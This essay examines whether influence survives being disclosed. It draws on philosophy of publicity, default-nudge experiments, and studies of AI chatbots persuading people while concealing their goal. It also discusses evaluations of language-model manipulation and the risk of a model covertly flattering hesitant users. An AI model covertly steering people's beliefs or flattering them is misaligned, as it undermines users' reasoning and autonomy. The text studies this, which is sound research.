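# Does influence survive being disclosed? Disclosure and forewarning experiments as a test for manipulation

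## What does it mean to test influence by disclosing it?

In a disclosure experiment, researchers tell people about an attempt to influence them and measure how much of the influence remains. Psychologists have run these experiments on speeches and advertisements, behavioural scientists on forms with one option already ticked, and political scientists, more recently, on conversations with AI chatbots. The experiments bear on an old moral idea that influence is suspect if it works only while the person being influenced does not know about it. If that idea is right, disclosure might help to separate manipulation from honest persuasion.

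Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, used the method on 1,500 adults in the United Kingdom. Each participant rated one of 60 policies, chatted about it with an AI chatbot, and rated it again. The chatbot was instructed to persuade the participant with facts, studies and expert opinion, without revealing that goal. About a third of the participants went straight into the chat. Another third first saw a card telling them that they would be talking to an AI. The rest saw the same card with an added warning, "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion," followed by the policy the chatbot would argue for, the text of its instructions, and a note that those instructions forbade it to mention its purpose.

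### The basic experiment

A disclosure experiment works like a medical trial. Researchers randomly choose who receives the disclosure, so the groups should be similar in age, politics, stubbornness and everything else that might affect the result. Everyone is exposed to the same influence and answers the same questions afterwards. If people who read the disclosure change their minds less, by more than chance would explain, the disclosure caused the difference.

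Without random assignment, it is hard to tell whether disclosure caused a change. In *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a study of a chatbot that adapted to hidden physiological sensing, every participant learned about the sensing halfway through the session. Any change in the second half could have come from the disclosure, boredom, or practice with the task. The remedy given in the paper is to tell some participants about the sensing and not others.

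Keeping the influence the same also takes some care. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr never sent participants' group assignments to the server that ran the chatbot, so the model could not tailor its case to people who knew its purpose. In a dialogue experiment, though, researchers can hold the persuader's instructions constant but not its words. Unlike a recorded speech, a chatbot's replies depend on what people type, and people who know its purpose may type more objections.

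A disclosure can test influence only if participants read it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr kept participants on the disclosure card for at least ten seconds, repeated a short version in a banner above and below the chat, and asked them at the end what they remembered seeing.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Legitimate persuasion means changing someone's mind with reasons and evidence that the person can examine and reject. A pharmacist who shows a customer the trial results for a cheaper drug is doing this. Manipulation is influence that bypasses or weakens a person's reasoning, as when a salesman invents a deadline so that the customer has no time to compare prices. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) make much the same distinction in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a study from the AI company Google DeepMind. They describe rational persuasion as supplying facts and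 sound reasons, and succeeding only if these withstand the person's scrutiny.

They also count transparent goals among the marks of rational persuasion, and others emphasize openness more. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of manipulative dialogues with language models, describes manipulation as the covert pursuit of an objective that the user has no reason to suspect. Under the European Commission's guidelines, as summarized by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), "lawful persuasion" by an AI system should include an explanation of the system's objectives and functioning. Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation has to be hidden, since nagging and peer pressure, two of the examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), happen openly.

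If manipulation is secret by definition, then influence stops being manipulation once its aim and method are announced, and no experiment could discover whether manipulation survives disclosure. The working definition therefore has to leave out secrecy and refer only to what the influence does to a person's reasoning. Experiments can then test whether manipulation tends to need secrecy.

The chatbot in the British experiment could count as a legitimate persuader or a manipulator, depending on the definition. It offered evidence and had instructions to build a logical case, which is how legitimate persuasion works, provided the evidence was sound. It also concealed its goal, which is the central feature of manipulation on the covert-objective view.

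### Why a change of attitude is not enough

Most research on AI influence simply measures how much people's opinions change. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad review of the evidence on risks from AI, describes the usual procedure, in which researchers ask people how much they agree with a statement, have them read AI-written text or talk with an AI, and ask again. This measure can't distinguish a ten-point rise caused by a good study the person had never heard of from one caused by a false sense of urgency.

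Some evaluations don't distinguish persuasion from manipulation. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines its risk category so that a significant shift of opinion indicates "successful persuasion and manipulation". By that rule, a model that used accurate evidence to talk people out of a false belief would get the same score as one that frightened them out of it.

Akbulut and colleagues go further by measuring both the manipulative cues in a chatbot's messages and the change in participants' beliefs and behaviour. An AI judge counts the cues, which include appeals to guilt, false promises and invented scarcity. They call the second measure "persuasive efficacy" and avoid the word "manipulative" because ordinary arguments may also have contributed to the change. They also correlate the two measures, which can show which cues tend to accompany changed minds but not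 whether a cue caused the change. The same conversation also contained arguments, and the chatbot may have used certain cues more often when it met resistance.

Disclosure may help researchers test for manipulation because it is an intervention. The researcher changes only what the person knows about the influence and observes whether the effect changes. Google DeepMind (2026) has added harmful manipulation, on an exploratory basis, to the dangerous capabilities for which it tests its models. A test that cannot distinguish manipulation from good argument will tend to flag any model that explains things well.

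The underlying idea is called the publicity test, which holds that conduct is suspect if the person doing it could not openly declare it. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, uses a version of this test. It treats it as a red flag for manipulation if Claude would not be comfortable sharing how it is influencing someone, or expects the person to be upset on finding out. That version concerns willingness to disclose and the reaction to disclosure, while the experiments examine a narrower version, on which influence is suspect if it stops working once declared. The two versions can give different results, since a company might willingly disclose a technique that then stops working, and people might resent a technique that still works on them after it is disclosed.

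### What to disclose, and when

Disclosing influence can mean telling people several different things. An identity label says only that a message or conversation partner is an AI. Aim disclosure tells people what the persuader wants them to believe or do, such as "this chatbot is meant to persuade you to support a higher sugar tax." Tactic disclosure names the technique and explains how it works, for instance by telling an online shopper that a countdown clock is there to hurry the decision. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) proposes an interface for exposing manipulative tactics in language models, which would build this kind of disclosure into the conversation. Effect disclosure tells people that those who see a message like this one usually move towards its position, and perhaps by how much.

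Much of the vocabulary comes from work on default nudges, which preselect an option that takes effect unless the person changes it. *Transparent by choice* (Paunov, Vogel and colleagues, 2022) gives the acceptance of tracking cookies on websites as a familiar example. Unlike a speech or a chatbot, a default offers no argument. *Nudgeability* (de Ridder, Kroese and van Gestel, 2021), a review of this research, distinguishes between disclosing a default's presence, its source, its purpose and its mechanism. One of its sample sentences explains the mechanism: "people often stick with a choice option which is preselected for them". Another warns only that the preselected values might influence the decision, without saying who wants that effect or why.

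Real disclosures often combine these kinds of information. The longer card in the chatbot experiment gave the AI label, the aim, the method and the instruction to conceal. A combined disclosure like that can show whether full candour matters, but finding out which piece of information caused the effect requires further groups that each read a different part.

Timing varies as well. Forewarning comes before the message and tells people that someone will try to persuade them, or what position the speaker will defend. For example, a teacher might announce that a visitor is about to argue for abolishing homework. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* (Fransen, Smit and Verlegh, 2015) uses the term for warnings of both intent and content. The difference matters because people can prepare few objections unless they know the position. Disclosure can also come during the influence,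 such as in a banner that stays on the screen.

In a debriefing, researchers tell participants afterwards what was done to them. Akbulut and colleagues led some participants to believe they could donate to a charity that the researchers had invented, then corrected this at the end with a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz. Debriefing normally ends a study, so to use it as a test of influence, researchers have to ask for the judgment again and let people revise it. Unlike a forewarned person, who can guard against a message while hearing it, a debriefed person has to undo an effect already in place, and may keep the earlier answer just to look consistent. A comparison group that can revise its answers without learning anything new helps to separate lasting influence from the wish to look consistent.

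### What people do with the information

Psychologists have named several ways a disclosure can change an effect. One is persuasion knowledge, a person's understanding that someone is trying to persuade them, and how. A viewer who sees a puppy in a car advertisement and thinks "they want me to feel warm about the car" is using it. Another is counterarguing, which means silently objecting to a message while still reading or hearing it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured counterarguing by asking participants how much they agreed with statements such as "I looked for flaws in the arguments."

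Reactance is resistance aroused by the feeling that one's freedom to choose is under threat. Someone who had half decided to take up running may drop the plan when a poster orders them to exercise. Fransen and colleagues say reactance can arise even when the message agrees with what the person already thinks or serves their interests. This difference from counterarguing matters for the test, because a person who counterargues is at least engaging with the case, even if badly, while a person feeling reactance may be resisting the pressure instead.

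Inoculation goes beyond disclosure by preparing people to resist a message. It warns them and shows them a weakened or explained example, such as a weak version of a conspiracy theory with its rebuttal. The name comes from psychologist William McGuire's comparison with vaccines, described in *Persuading Others to Avoid Persuasion*. Because inoculation usually gives people counterarguments along with the warning, a drop in the message's effect afterwards does not show that awareness alone caused it.

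### The survival ratio

The survival ratio is the effect with disclosure divided by the effect without it. It puts results from different experiments on one scale, though it is not an established metric. Suppose a chatbot raises average support for a policy from 50 to 60 on a 100-point scale among people who do not know its aim, and from 50 to 56 among people who do. The effects are 10 and 6 points, so the ratio is 6 ÷ 10 = 0.6. A ratio of 1 means that disclosure made no difference, and a ratio of 0 means that it eliminated the effect. A ratio above 1 means that disclosure strengthened the influence, and a negative ratio means that people moved in the opposite direction.

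Like any average, the ratio can hide differences between people. A value of 0.6 could mean that everyone kept 60 per cent of the change, or that six people in ten kept all of it and four gave it up entirely. The ratio is also unreliable when the undisclosed effect is small. If each of the two effects in the example has a standard error of 1 point, a rough 95 per cent interval for the ratio runs from about 0.37 to 0.83. If the effects were 2 points and 1.2 points with the same standard errors, the ratio would still be 0.6, but the interval would run from below zero to well above 1, and we could conclude almost nothing about whether the influence survives disclosure.

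### The hypothesis and its two errors

The hypothesis is that legitimate persuasion still works after it is disclosed, but manipulation does not. This is plausible because evidence does not get worse when the listener learns that the speaker wants to convince them, whereas a customer who learns that the salesman made up a deadline no longer has that reason to hurry.

Used as a test, the hypothesis can wrongly flag an honest argument as manipulative, or miss a tactic that is manipulative. If a doctor opens with "I am going to try to talk you into this vaccine", the patient may stop listening, even if the evidence that follows is excellent. The low ratio would then reflect the patient's suspicion rather than a defect in the argument. In the other case, a man may know that his mother is making him feel guilty about missing dinner, recognise how she does it, and go to dinner anyway. The ratio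 is then 1, because recognising the tactic did not weaken her influence.

Raising the cut-off for legitimate influence from 0.6 to 0.9 would misclassify more honest arguments as manipulation, and lowering it to 0.3 would let more manipulation pass as legitimate. Whether 0.6 is the right cut-off depends on how the ratios of known honest arguments and known manipulative tactics are distributed, and the two groups may overlap too much for any cut-off to work.

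## Why would dependence on secrecy be a sign of manipulation?

People who notice that someone is steering them can object, ask for reasons or walk away. Someone who has to hide their influence may be trying to prevent those responses. Philosophers first developed this suspicion long before the experiments, mostly with governments in mind. They asked whether a policy is unjust if it would fail as soon as the state announced it.

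### Kant on plans that fail when announced

Immanuel Kant gave the idea its classic form in an appendix to *Perpetual Peace* (1795). He wrote that actions affecting other people's rights are wrong "if their maxim is incompatible with publicity". A maxim is the principle a person acts on, such as "I will break a treaty whenever it pays." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* points out two limits of the test. It applies to the principle behind an action, so a government may keep the action itself secret if it could announce the principle. It also can show only that a maxim is wrong, not that it is right.

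Kant described two ways for a maxim to fail. Announcing it may defeat its purpose, or it may provoke opposition from everyone, which he attributed to the maxim's threat of injustice to everyone. Universal opposition, at least from a rational public, would be good evidence of unfairness, but a defeated purpose may show only that other people took countermeasures. Yet Kant's own examples rely on defeated purposes. In one, a large state wants to absorb a small neighbour that breaks up its territory. If it announced this principle, the plan would collapse because the smaller states would unite or rival powers would compete for the same territory. Kant took this as a sign that the plan is illegitimate.

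The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises two difficulties for this reasoning. A large state that knows nobody will help the small state could announce the principle and carry it out anyway, but its strength would not make the annexation just. Conversely, police who announce the date of a raid on the local mafia will find nobody at home, but that does not make the raid unjust.

Both difficulties carry over to persuasion. A manager might say openly, "I'm going to make you feel guilty until you take the weekend shift," and succeed because the employee can't risk falling out with her. Her influence survives disclosure for much the same reason as the strong state's annexation does. An honest negotiator, however, may lose her advantage by revealing how badly she needs the deal, although she has tricked nobody.

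### Sidgwick's case for secrecy

The English philosopher Henry Sidgwick, a utilitarian who judged actions by their effect on overall happiness, thought that secrecy could sometimes make an action right. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) he argued that it may be right to do, and to recommend privately, "what it would not be right to advocate openly".

Sidgwick argued that an occasional lie may do more good than harm, but that if everyone came to regard such lies as legitimate, the general reluctance to lie would fade. The few who understand the exception should therefore keep quiet about it. He contrasted this with celibacy, which would also be a disaster if it were universal. People can openly accept that anyone may stay single, because knowing this does not weaken the wish to marry. He added that the doctrine of secret morality should itself stay fairly secret.

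The contrast between lying and celibacy resembles a disclosure experiment, since Sidgwick was comparing how people behave with and without a piece of knowledge. But he drew a different conclusion. If behaviour changes once people know, this may show only that they would misapply the knowledge.

Sidgwick's argument is a weaker objection to the publicity test than it first appears. He argued that secret conduct can be right, but an influence can be right and still be manipulative. A test for manipulation doesn't also have to determine whether the manipulation was justified. For example, a woman who invents an errand to get her brother to his surprise party is mildly manipulating him, though he will probably thank her.

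### Rawls, Thaler and Sunstein on public policy

The American philosopher John Rawls made publicity a requirement for the main institutions of a society. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), a system of rules is public when everyone who takes part knows what the rules demand and knows that the others know it too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this excludes moral principles that succeed only if some people do not know that the principles apply. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls added that the full justification for a society's principles of justice should be available to the public. His main concern was that people should know what they may do and what to expect of one another, since it is unfair to punish someone for breaking a rule they could not have known.

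In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein recommend that governments steer people by arranging their choices, without forbidding any option. To limit such steering, they adopt a rule from Rawls that a government should never choose a policy it would be unable or unwilling to defend publicly to its own citizens. Hansen and Jespersen's *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice* (2013) quotes their two reasons for the rule. The practical reason is that a government will face embarrassment if an indefensible policy comes to light. The moral reason is that a government that adopts such a policy fails to respect its citizens and treats them "as tools for its own manipulation".

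Thaler and Sunstein themselves raised a case that this rule does not settle. Suppose a government announced in advance that it would use subliminal advertising, which influences viewers without their noticing. The government would be open about the policy, but Thaler and Sunstein still objected because people cannot see the influence and so cannot monitor it.

Hansen and Jespersen argue that this objection adds visibility as a second, stricter standard. Applied consistently, that standard would exclude many influences that seem harmless. Smaller cafeteria plates get people to eat less without their noticing. On Lake Shore Drive in Chicago, stripes painted before a dangerous curve make drivers feel they are speeding up, so they brake. The visibility standard is also hard to reconcile with Thaler and Sunstein's view that no arrangement of choices is neutral. A cafeteria manager who knows that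 plate size matters still has to choose a size. Using that knowledge to improve the diners' health would break the rule, even though ignoring their health would neglect her responsibility.

They also deny that meeting the original rule makes a nudge acceptable. Straightforward paternalism can meet it, since a minister may be happy to defend on television a policy of steering people towards whatever the minister thinks best. More generally, I think willingness to defend a method reflects the influencer's confidence, which may be misplaced.

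Hansen and Jespersen instead call a nudge transparent if we can reasonably expect the person being nudged to work out both what it is meant to do and how it works. Footprints painted on the pavement towards a litter bin meet this standard, but the smaller plates do not.

### Williams on how people came to believe something

The philosopher Bernard Williams applied a related idea to beliefs that people already hold. In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002) he called it the critical theory test, after the tradition of social criticism concerned with beliefs that serve the powerful. The test applies, for example, when people at the bottom of a hierarchy think their position is fair because those at the top taught them to. Williams asked whether they would give up the belief if they properly understood how they had come to hold it. If they would, their acceptance does little to justify the hierarchy.

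Williams's question is the closest precursor to the experiments that use debriefing. Both concern whether a belief someone already holds survives an explanation of where it came from. But Williams was asking about people who properly understand that origin, whereas participants in an experiment may skim the explanation or doubt it.

The result of disclosure can be misleading even when people fully understand what they are told. A man who learns that a leaflet about a drug came from its manufacturer may sensibly stop believing it, although every figure in it is correct. People can also keep a belief for different reasons than the ones they started with. A girl whose parents frightened her into believing that smoking was dangerous may later read the medical evidence. Telling her about the frightening will not change her mind, because by then she has better reasons.

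### Three claims about openness

Discussions of publicity often treat three claims as one. The first is that the influencer would be willing to defend the method in public, which is Thaler and Sunstein's rule. The second is that a watchful person could detect the influence. The third, and the only one that disclosure experiments test, is that the influence would still work on people who knew about it.

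The philosopher Luc Bovens developed the claim about detection in *The Ethics of Nudge* (2009). He distinguished between type transparency, where a government is open about using a kind of technique, and token transparency, where people can recognise each use of it. The announced subliminal advertising has type transparency but not token transparency. According to *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility* (De Marco and Douglas, 2023), Bovens asks that a watchful person be able to recognise each use and identify the intention behind it, but the person does not have to notice it.

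People can also detect different things about an influence. De Marco and Douglas use the example of a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level. A diner could notice where the food is, realise that its position affects what people choose, or realise that someone put it there for that reason. Many diners will notice only where the food is.

Some of these claims can be true of a method when others are false. Suppose a council puts up speed-camera boxes along a road and leaves some of them empty. The council is willing to defend this policy in public, but even a watchful driver cannot tell which boxes are empty, and a driver who learns that the next box is empty has no reason to slow down for it. The effect of disclosure also depends on what drivers are told. If the council announces only that some boxes are empty, most drivers will probably still slow down, because any box might hold a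 camera. The same influence could therefore have a survival ratio near 1 when people learn about the general practice and near 0 when they learn about the particular case.

A subscription that takes an hour on the telephone to cancel shows the reverse. The company would rather not defend this arrangement in public, but customers can see what is going on, and many give up anyway. Whether people can detect an influence is also a separate question from whether it still works once they know about it. A watchful shopper can notice that a countdown clock restarts whenever the page reloads, and then she will not hurry. The trick behind the stripes in Chicago is hard to notice while driving, but a driver who has read about it probably still feels as if the car is speeding up, just as people generally go on seeing a visual illusion after someone has explained it.

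De Marco and Douglas find four meanings of "transparent" in the literature on nudges: the nudger could defend the nudge, the nudger tells people about it, people could easily become aware of it, or people are aware of it. None of these meanings concerns whether the nudge still works once people know about it. The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch, for example, want governments to tell people about efforts to shape their choices even if this makes those efforts less effective. They think disclosure is worth that loss, and they do not treat the loss as evidence about the method.

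De Marco and Douglas argue that people can resist influences they cannot notice, and conclude that the link between an influence being easy to resist and being transparent is weak at best. For example, a diner who dislikes salad is still free to walk past the one at eye level, even if she doesn't suspect that anyone placed it there deliberately.

Bovens claimed that nudges "do work best in the dark", so the more token transparency we demand, the less effective they become. Hansen and Jespersen replied with examples of nudges that work openly, such as relaxing music during boarding, which calms passengers who know why the airline is playing it. A sticker beside a light switch seems to work because people notice it. Experiments on disclosed defaults have since tested Bovens's claim.

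They also suggest that transparency undermines a nudge mainly when people disagree with its aim, and so filters out changes that people do not support. If this is right, the survival ratio partly measures agreement with the nudge's aim. Once disclosed, a preselected pension plan might keep its effect among employees who have been meaning to save and lose it among those who need the cash this month, even though the method is the same for both groups.

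### Manipulation as hidden influence

The view that manipulation is a kind of hidden influence gives the publicity test its best support. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as the use of information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. They call influence covert when people are not conscious of it and "couldn't easily become aware of" it if they tried to understand what was affecting their decision (quoted in Klenk, 2021, *(Online) manipulation*). On this view, an attempt at manipulation fails if the target sees through it.

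Klenk rejects this view, but he first explains why it is attractive. Philosophers usually place manipulation between persuasion and coercion, and it is hard to say what distinguishes it from either. Suppose a woman sees exactly how someone is influencing her. If she goes along willingly, it is unclear what is wrong with the influence, and if she goes along unwillingly, it looks like coercion. Hidden influence can fall between the two, because she makes her own decision but someone has secretly tampered with it.

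Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) reason in nearly the same way in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*. They consider influence that a person is aware of to be persuasion if the person meaningfully assents to it and coercion if not, and conclude that manipulation probably requires covertness. They add that people cannot consent to covert influence and may fail to resist it when they would have wanted to.

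The case for the publicity test is that if manipulation exploits a weakness, a person who learns about it can compensate, for example by waiting a day before buying, and the effect should then shrink. A sound argument exploits no weakness, so there is nothing to compensate for.

This reasoning assumes that people can compensate for a weakness once they know someone is exploiting it. It also treats hidden influence as influence that has to be hidden to work. The chatbot in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment hid its goal from some participants, but the researchers had to measure whether its persuasion depended on that. If a hidden influence exploits a weakness but would work equally well in the open, Susser and colleagues' definition counts it as manipulation but the publicity test does not.

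Klenk's deeper objection is that this definition makes whether someone counts as a manipulator depend on how alert the victim is. A car salesman who plays on two customers' pride in exactly the same way would manipulate the one who doesn't notice but not the one who does. The definition also encourages governments to teach the public to spot manipulation, when they might do better to restrain the people doing it. Counting attempts as manipulation would solve much of this, but Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation succeeds only if the target is unaware of it.

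### Open manipulation and unnoticed help

Some victims also seem to fully understand how they are being manipulated. In an example Klenk takes from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, a father thinks New York is too dangerous for his daughter to visit. He spends a weekend telling her that he and her mother will be sick with fear if she goes, and she cancels out of guilt. In another, from Moti Gorin, a worker is competing with a recovering alcoholic for a promotion. Making no secret of his aim, he drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and praises drunkenness until she relapses.

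Defenders of the hidden-influence view could call these cases coercion, but they do not seem to fit the definition that Carroll and colleagues themselves cite, which is limiting someone's acceptable choices to a single option. The daughter could still have gone to New York. Experiments are needed to measure how much influence such tactics keep over people who recognise them, but the examples are enough to show that openness does not by definition rule out manipulation.

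Some influence also survives disclosure because it works through what people think of one another. Klenk describes a case from the Second World War in which Japanese propagandists promised good treatment to African American soldiers who defected. Those soldiers knew the promise was false and meant to spread distrust. But the white soldiers could not be sure that the African American soldiers knew this, or that other white soldiers trusted them, and the distrust spread anyway. Explaining the trick privately to each soldier would not have been enough, because each would still have wondered what the others believed.

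A definition of manipulation based on hiddenness also has the opposite problem, because much innocent influence goes unnoticed. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, points out that many decisions come from mental processes that people never observe, and that these often seem legitimate. A traveller who asks for directions may trust a stranger partly because of his local accent, without realising it, but the stranger has not manipulated her. The publicity test handles this case better. If she learned of the accent's effect, she would probably still follow the directions, and with good reason, since locals tend to know the streets.

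There are similar counterexamples to defining manipulation as influence that bypasses reasoning. Klenk notes that people often accept what a credible source tells them without conscious deliberation, which is not normally manipulation, and that peer pressure and charm can manipulate people without bypassing their reasoning. Widening the definition to include influence that degrades reasoning helps with peer pressure, but researchers must still decide which mental shortcuts are sensible and which are weaknesses. Disclosing the influence cannot settle this, because people may then abandon a sensible shortcut or keep using a bad one.

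### Careless persuaders and faulty states of mind

On Klenk's own account, manipulation is careless influence. A manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and chooses a method without caring whether it will show that person any reasons there may be for doing so. Because the manipulator may plan everything else carefully, Klenk later preferred the word "indifference". He suspects that manipulation in this sense is often permissible, as when parents manipulate their young children.

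On this account, whether influence is manipulative depends on why the influencer chose the method, whereas a disclosure experiment measures how the audience responds. Suppose two charities send out the same accurate leaflet about malaria. One chose it because it explains the problem well. The other chose it because it raised more money than a leaflet full of false statistics, which the charity would have used just as readily. Readers respond identically and the survival ratios are the same, but on Klenk's account only the second charity is manipulating them. In the 2024 article, he notes that the sentence "you promised to give it to me!" can be part of a guilt trip or an ordinary conversation, and that the words alone do not show which.

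Robert Noggle focuses instead on the state of mind that the manipulator tries to produce. As Klenk summarises his account, manipulation is an attempt to trick someone into violating a norm of belief, desire or emotion. The result might be a false belief, an inappropriate desire, or guilt that the person has no reason to feel. Noggle later described the manipulator as intending to induce a mistake, a revision meant to cover pressure as well as trickery.

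If Noggle is right, the publicity test should be better at exposing manipulation through false beliefs than through misplaced feelings. A mother who gets a text message from a scammer posing as her son falsely believes that her son sent it, and once she learns who did, she has no reason to send money. Feelings don't always change when beliefs do, since people can know that they have done nothing wrong and still feel guilty.

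Judging manipulation by intent is also difficult when the influencer is a machine. Klenk describes software that tests several web page designs on different visitors and automatically installs whichever sells most. The winning design may mislead people even though nobody intended it to. His own account covers this case because the software selected the design for its effect, without regard to reasons. The publicity test can cover it too, because researchers can tell visitors how the page works and see whether they still buy, without first settling whether software has intentions.

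### Covertness in AI systems

Carroll and colleagues define covertness as the degree to which a person is unaware of how an AI system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. They consider it very hard to measure. The simplest method is to ask people whether they know what the system is doing, but people may be wrong, and even the designers may not understand the strategies a system has learned. Survey respondents also tend to say yes, so asking whether a chatbot tried to change their politics may lead some people to report an attempt they never noticed.

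Another approach is to measure how well people understand the system, for instance by checking whether they can predict what it will do. Someone who understands a system well should be harder to influence covertly. But Carroll and colleagues think complex systems are hard to understand this well, and that even when experts do understand them, explaining them to the public is also hard.

It is also unclear what people would have to be unaware of. Carroll and colleagues mention how the system makes decisions, how it was trained, and the fact that an AI system is operating at all, but they do not think any of these is clearly essential. Klenk raises the same problem for generative AI. If hiding how a message was produced is enough for manipulation, every unlabeled AI-written message is manipulative, including a correct weather forecast.

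These difficulties also affect disclosure experiments, because researchers can disclose only what they know. They can print a chatbot's instructions on a card, but if the model has picked up an unnoticed habit of flattering people who hesitate, the card will omit it. The experiment would then measure how much of the effect survives disclosure of the instructions, while the undisclosed flattery continued to influence both groups.

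Claude's constitution, as worded on Anthropic's website at the end of May 2026, tells Claude to treat its own influence on someone as a red flag for manipulation if it "wouldn't feel comfortable sharing" that influence or expects the person to be upset about it. The constitution calls this a heuristic and does not define manipulation by it, and it says the line between manipulation and respectful influence can be complicated.

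The first half of the heuristic is close to Thaler and Sunstein's rule and shares its weakness, since a model that saw nothing wrong with flattery would be comfortable admitting to it. The second half is closer to Williams, but it is about whether people would be upset, whereas he was concerned with whether they would change their minds. A student might be annoyed to learn that Claude had praised her essay mainly to make her more receptive to criticism, and still agree with all of the criticism.

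## Do default options still work when people are told about them?

Experiments can test Luc Bovens's claim that nudges work best in the dark. He expected that rearranging the food in a school cafeteria would improve students' diets less if the school told them why it had done so. He also thought employees might be less inclined to join Save More Tomorrow, a programme in which workers commit part of their future pay rises to savings, if someone explained the psychology behind it. In 2011 a House of Lords committee raised a similar concern. It preferred direct disclosure on ethical grounds but accepted nudges that a perceptive person could spot, partly because fuller openness might make them less effective.

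Most experiments since then have used default nudges, which are easy to study because researchers can add or remove a default by changing one tick on a form while keeping the wording the same for everyone.

### An end-of-life form with the answers already ticked

In *Warning*, Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015) asked people to complete a hypothetical advance directive, a document that tells doctors which treatments someone wants if they become too ill to say. The participants, alumni of Carnegie Mellon University and readers of the New York Times, were about 50 years old on average and better educated than most Americans. The article gives their number as 758 in one sentence and 1,027 in another. Each person chose an overall goal for their care and then decided about five treatments, including dialysis, a feeding tube and a ventilator. They could accept a treatment, decline it, or leave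 the decision to someone else.

Some directive forms had the life-prolonging answers already ticked, and others had the answers that favoured comfort ticked. To change an answer, participants had to tick another box and initial it. The researchers told some participants about the pre-ticked answers before they began and others only after they had finished. Everyone then completed the directive again on a form with nothing ticked.

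Participants learned what a default is, and that other people had received a form with the opposite answers ticked. They did not learn that defaults tend to sway people. The researchers also had no aim to disclose in giving someone a particular form, because they assigned the forms at random.

The pre-ticked options had no effect on people's choice of overall goal. More than 75 per cent of every group chose comfort over a longer life, probably because people already had firm views. The ticks did affect choices about the five specific treatments. Among people who did not yet know about the defaults, an average of 46.9 per cent chose the comfort option when it was ticked and 30.2 per cent when the opposite was ticked, a gap of 16.7 percentage points. Among people told beforehand, the gap was 9.5 points (50.7 against 41.2 per cent). Among people told afterwards, it was still 11 points on the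 blank second form (47.3 against 36.3 per cent).

Loewenstein and colleagues fairly concluded that disclosure may have weakened the default but did not eliminate it. Their further remark that policymakers can be open "with little diminution" in a nudge's impact is too optimistic, because the default lost over 40 per cent of its effect among people told beforehand. In that group, the default effect was statistically significant for the average of all five treatments, but for only one individual treatment, dialysis.

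The survival ratio also depends on which answer we count. For the comfort option, it is 0.57 among people told about the default beforehand and 0.66 among people told afterwards. For the option to prolong life, it is 0.63 and 0.85, respectively.

The people told afterwards learned about the ticks and received a blank form at the same time, so either could have reduced the effect. The experiment had no comparison group that received only the blank form.

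### Hot chocolate and a landlord's upgrades

People can notice that a box is already ticked without knowing that ticked boxes influence people, so Steffel, Williams and Pogacar (2016), in *Ethically Deployed Defaults*, told participants what effect the default was meant to have. In one experiment, 363 students imagined joining a social network and made 20 choices about sharing their personal information. They shared 6.41 items on average when the network shared everything by default and 4.81 when it shared nothing, and disclosure left this gap almost unchanged. A second experiment, which paid 429 online workers for optional surveys, had a similar result.

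The researchers also gave out free hot chocolate at an American university. The default was whipped cream on some occasions and no cream on others. Without disclosure, 100 per cent of people took the cream when it was the default and 6 per cent did when it was not. When a second sign explained the default and its purpose, the figures were 90 and 2 per cent. The choice was real, but few people care enough about whipped cream to resist a default.

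Two further experiments gave people more reason to resist. In the first, 779 adults imagined renting a flat with optional upgrades, either environmentally friendly or luxurious. Some had the upgrades included and could drop them for a lower rent, while others could add them for a higher rent. People chose 8.76 upgrades on average when the upgrades were included and 4.49 when they had to be added, and disclosing the landlord's intention did not shrink this difference.

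Disclosure reduced the number of luxury upgrades people chose from 6.12 to 4.88. It did so whether or not the upgrades were the default. The default still raised the number chosen by about as much as before, but people had become less interested in luxury upgrades altogether. A landlord who only compared his sales before and after adding the disclosure might wrongly conclude that the default had stopped working. Researchers can distinguish the two effects only if they also give the disclosure to people who do not have the upgrades preselected.

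In the second flat experiment, with 817 adults, some participants read that the landlord wanted a tax break and would keep the money. The default worked about as well for him as for a landlord who wanted to help the environment. Its effect also didn't depend on whether the landlord explained it before or after people chose. But participants who were told beforehand judged him more ethical and were more willing to deal with him again. About 90 per cent of participants could correctly identify which amenities had been the default.

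In *Managing Defaults*, Steffel, Williams and Pogacar explain why knowing about the default did not protect people from it. People compare other options with the preselected one, so they think mainly about reasons for keeping it. They cannot easily stop doing this just because they know that defaults are influential. When the researchers asked people to list reasons for preferring either option before choosing, the default had less effect. Unlike the disclosure, this exercise gave people a way to correct the bias.

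### Disclosing the influence or the purpose

The landlord's tenants learned about the default's purpose and its influence together. In *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?*, Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues separated the two. They gave 214 students in Rotterdam €10 each in real money and asked how much of it they would give to a climate fund that used donations to buy and retire carbon emission permits. One group typed in any amount they liked. The other four groups saw a button preset to €8, which they could accept or replace with another amount.

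The first of these four groups saw only the button. The second also read that the preset amount might influence their decision, the third read that it was meant to encourage higher donations, and the fourth read both statements. The researchers expected the warning about influence to lower donations by provoking reactance, and they expected the statement of purpose to raise donations.

Students gave €1.67 on average without a default and €3.24 with an undisclosed one. Those warned about the default's influence gave €2.49, those told its purpose gave €2.92, and those told both gave €2.85. Donations did not differ significantly among the four groups with a default, and the researchers found no sign that the warning provoked reactance.

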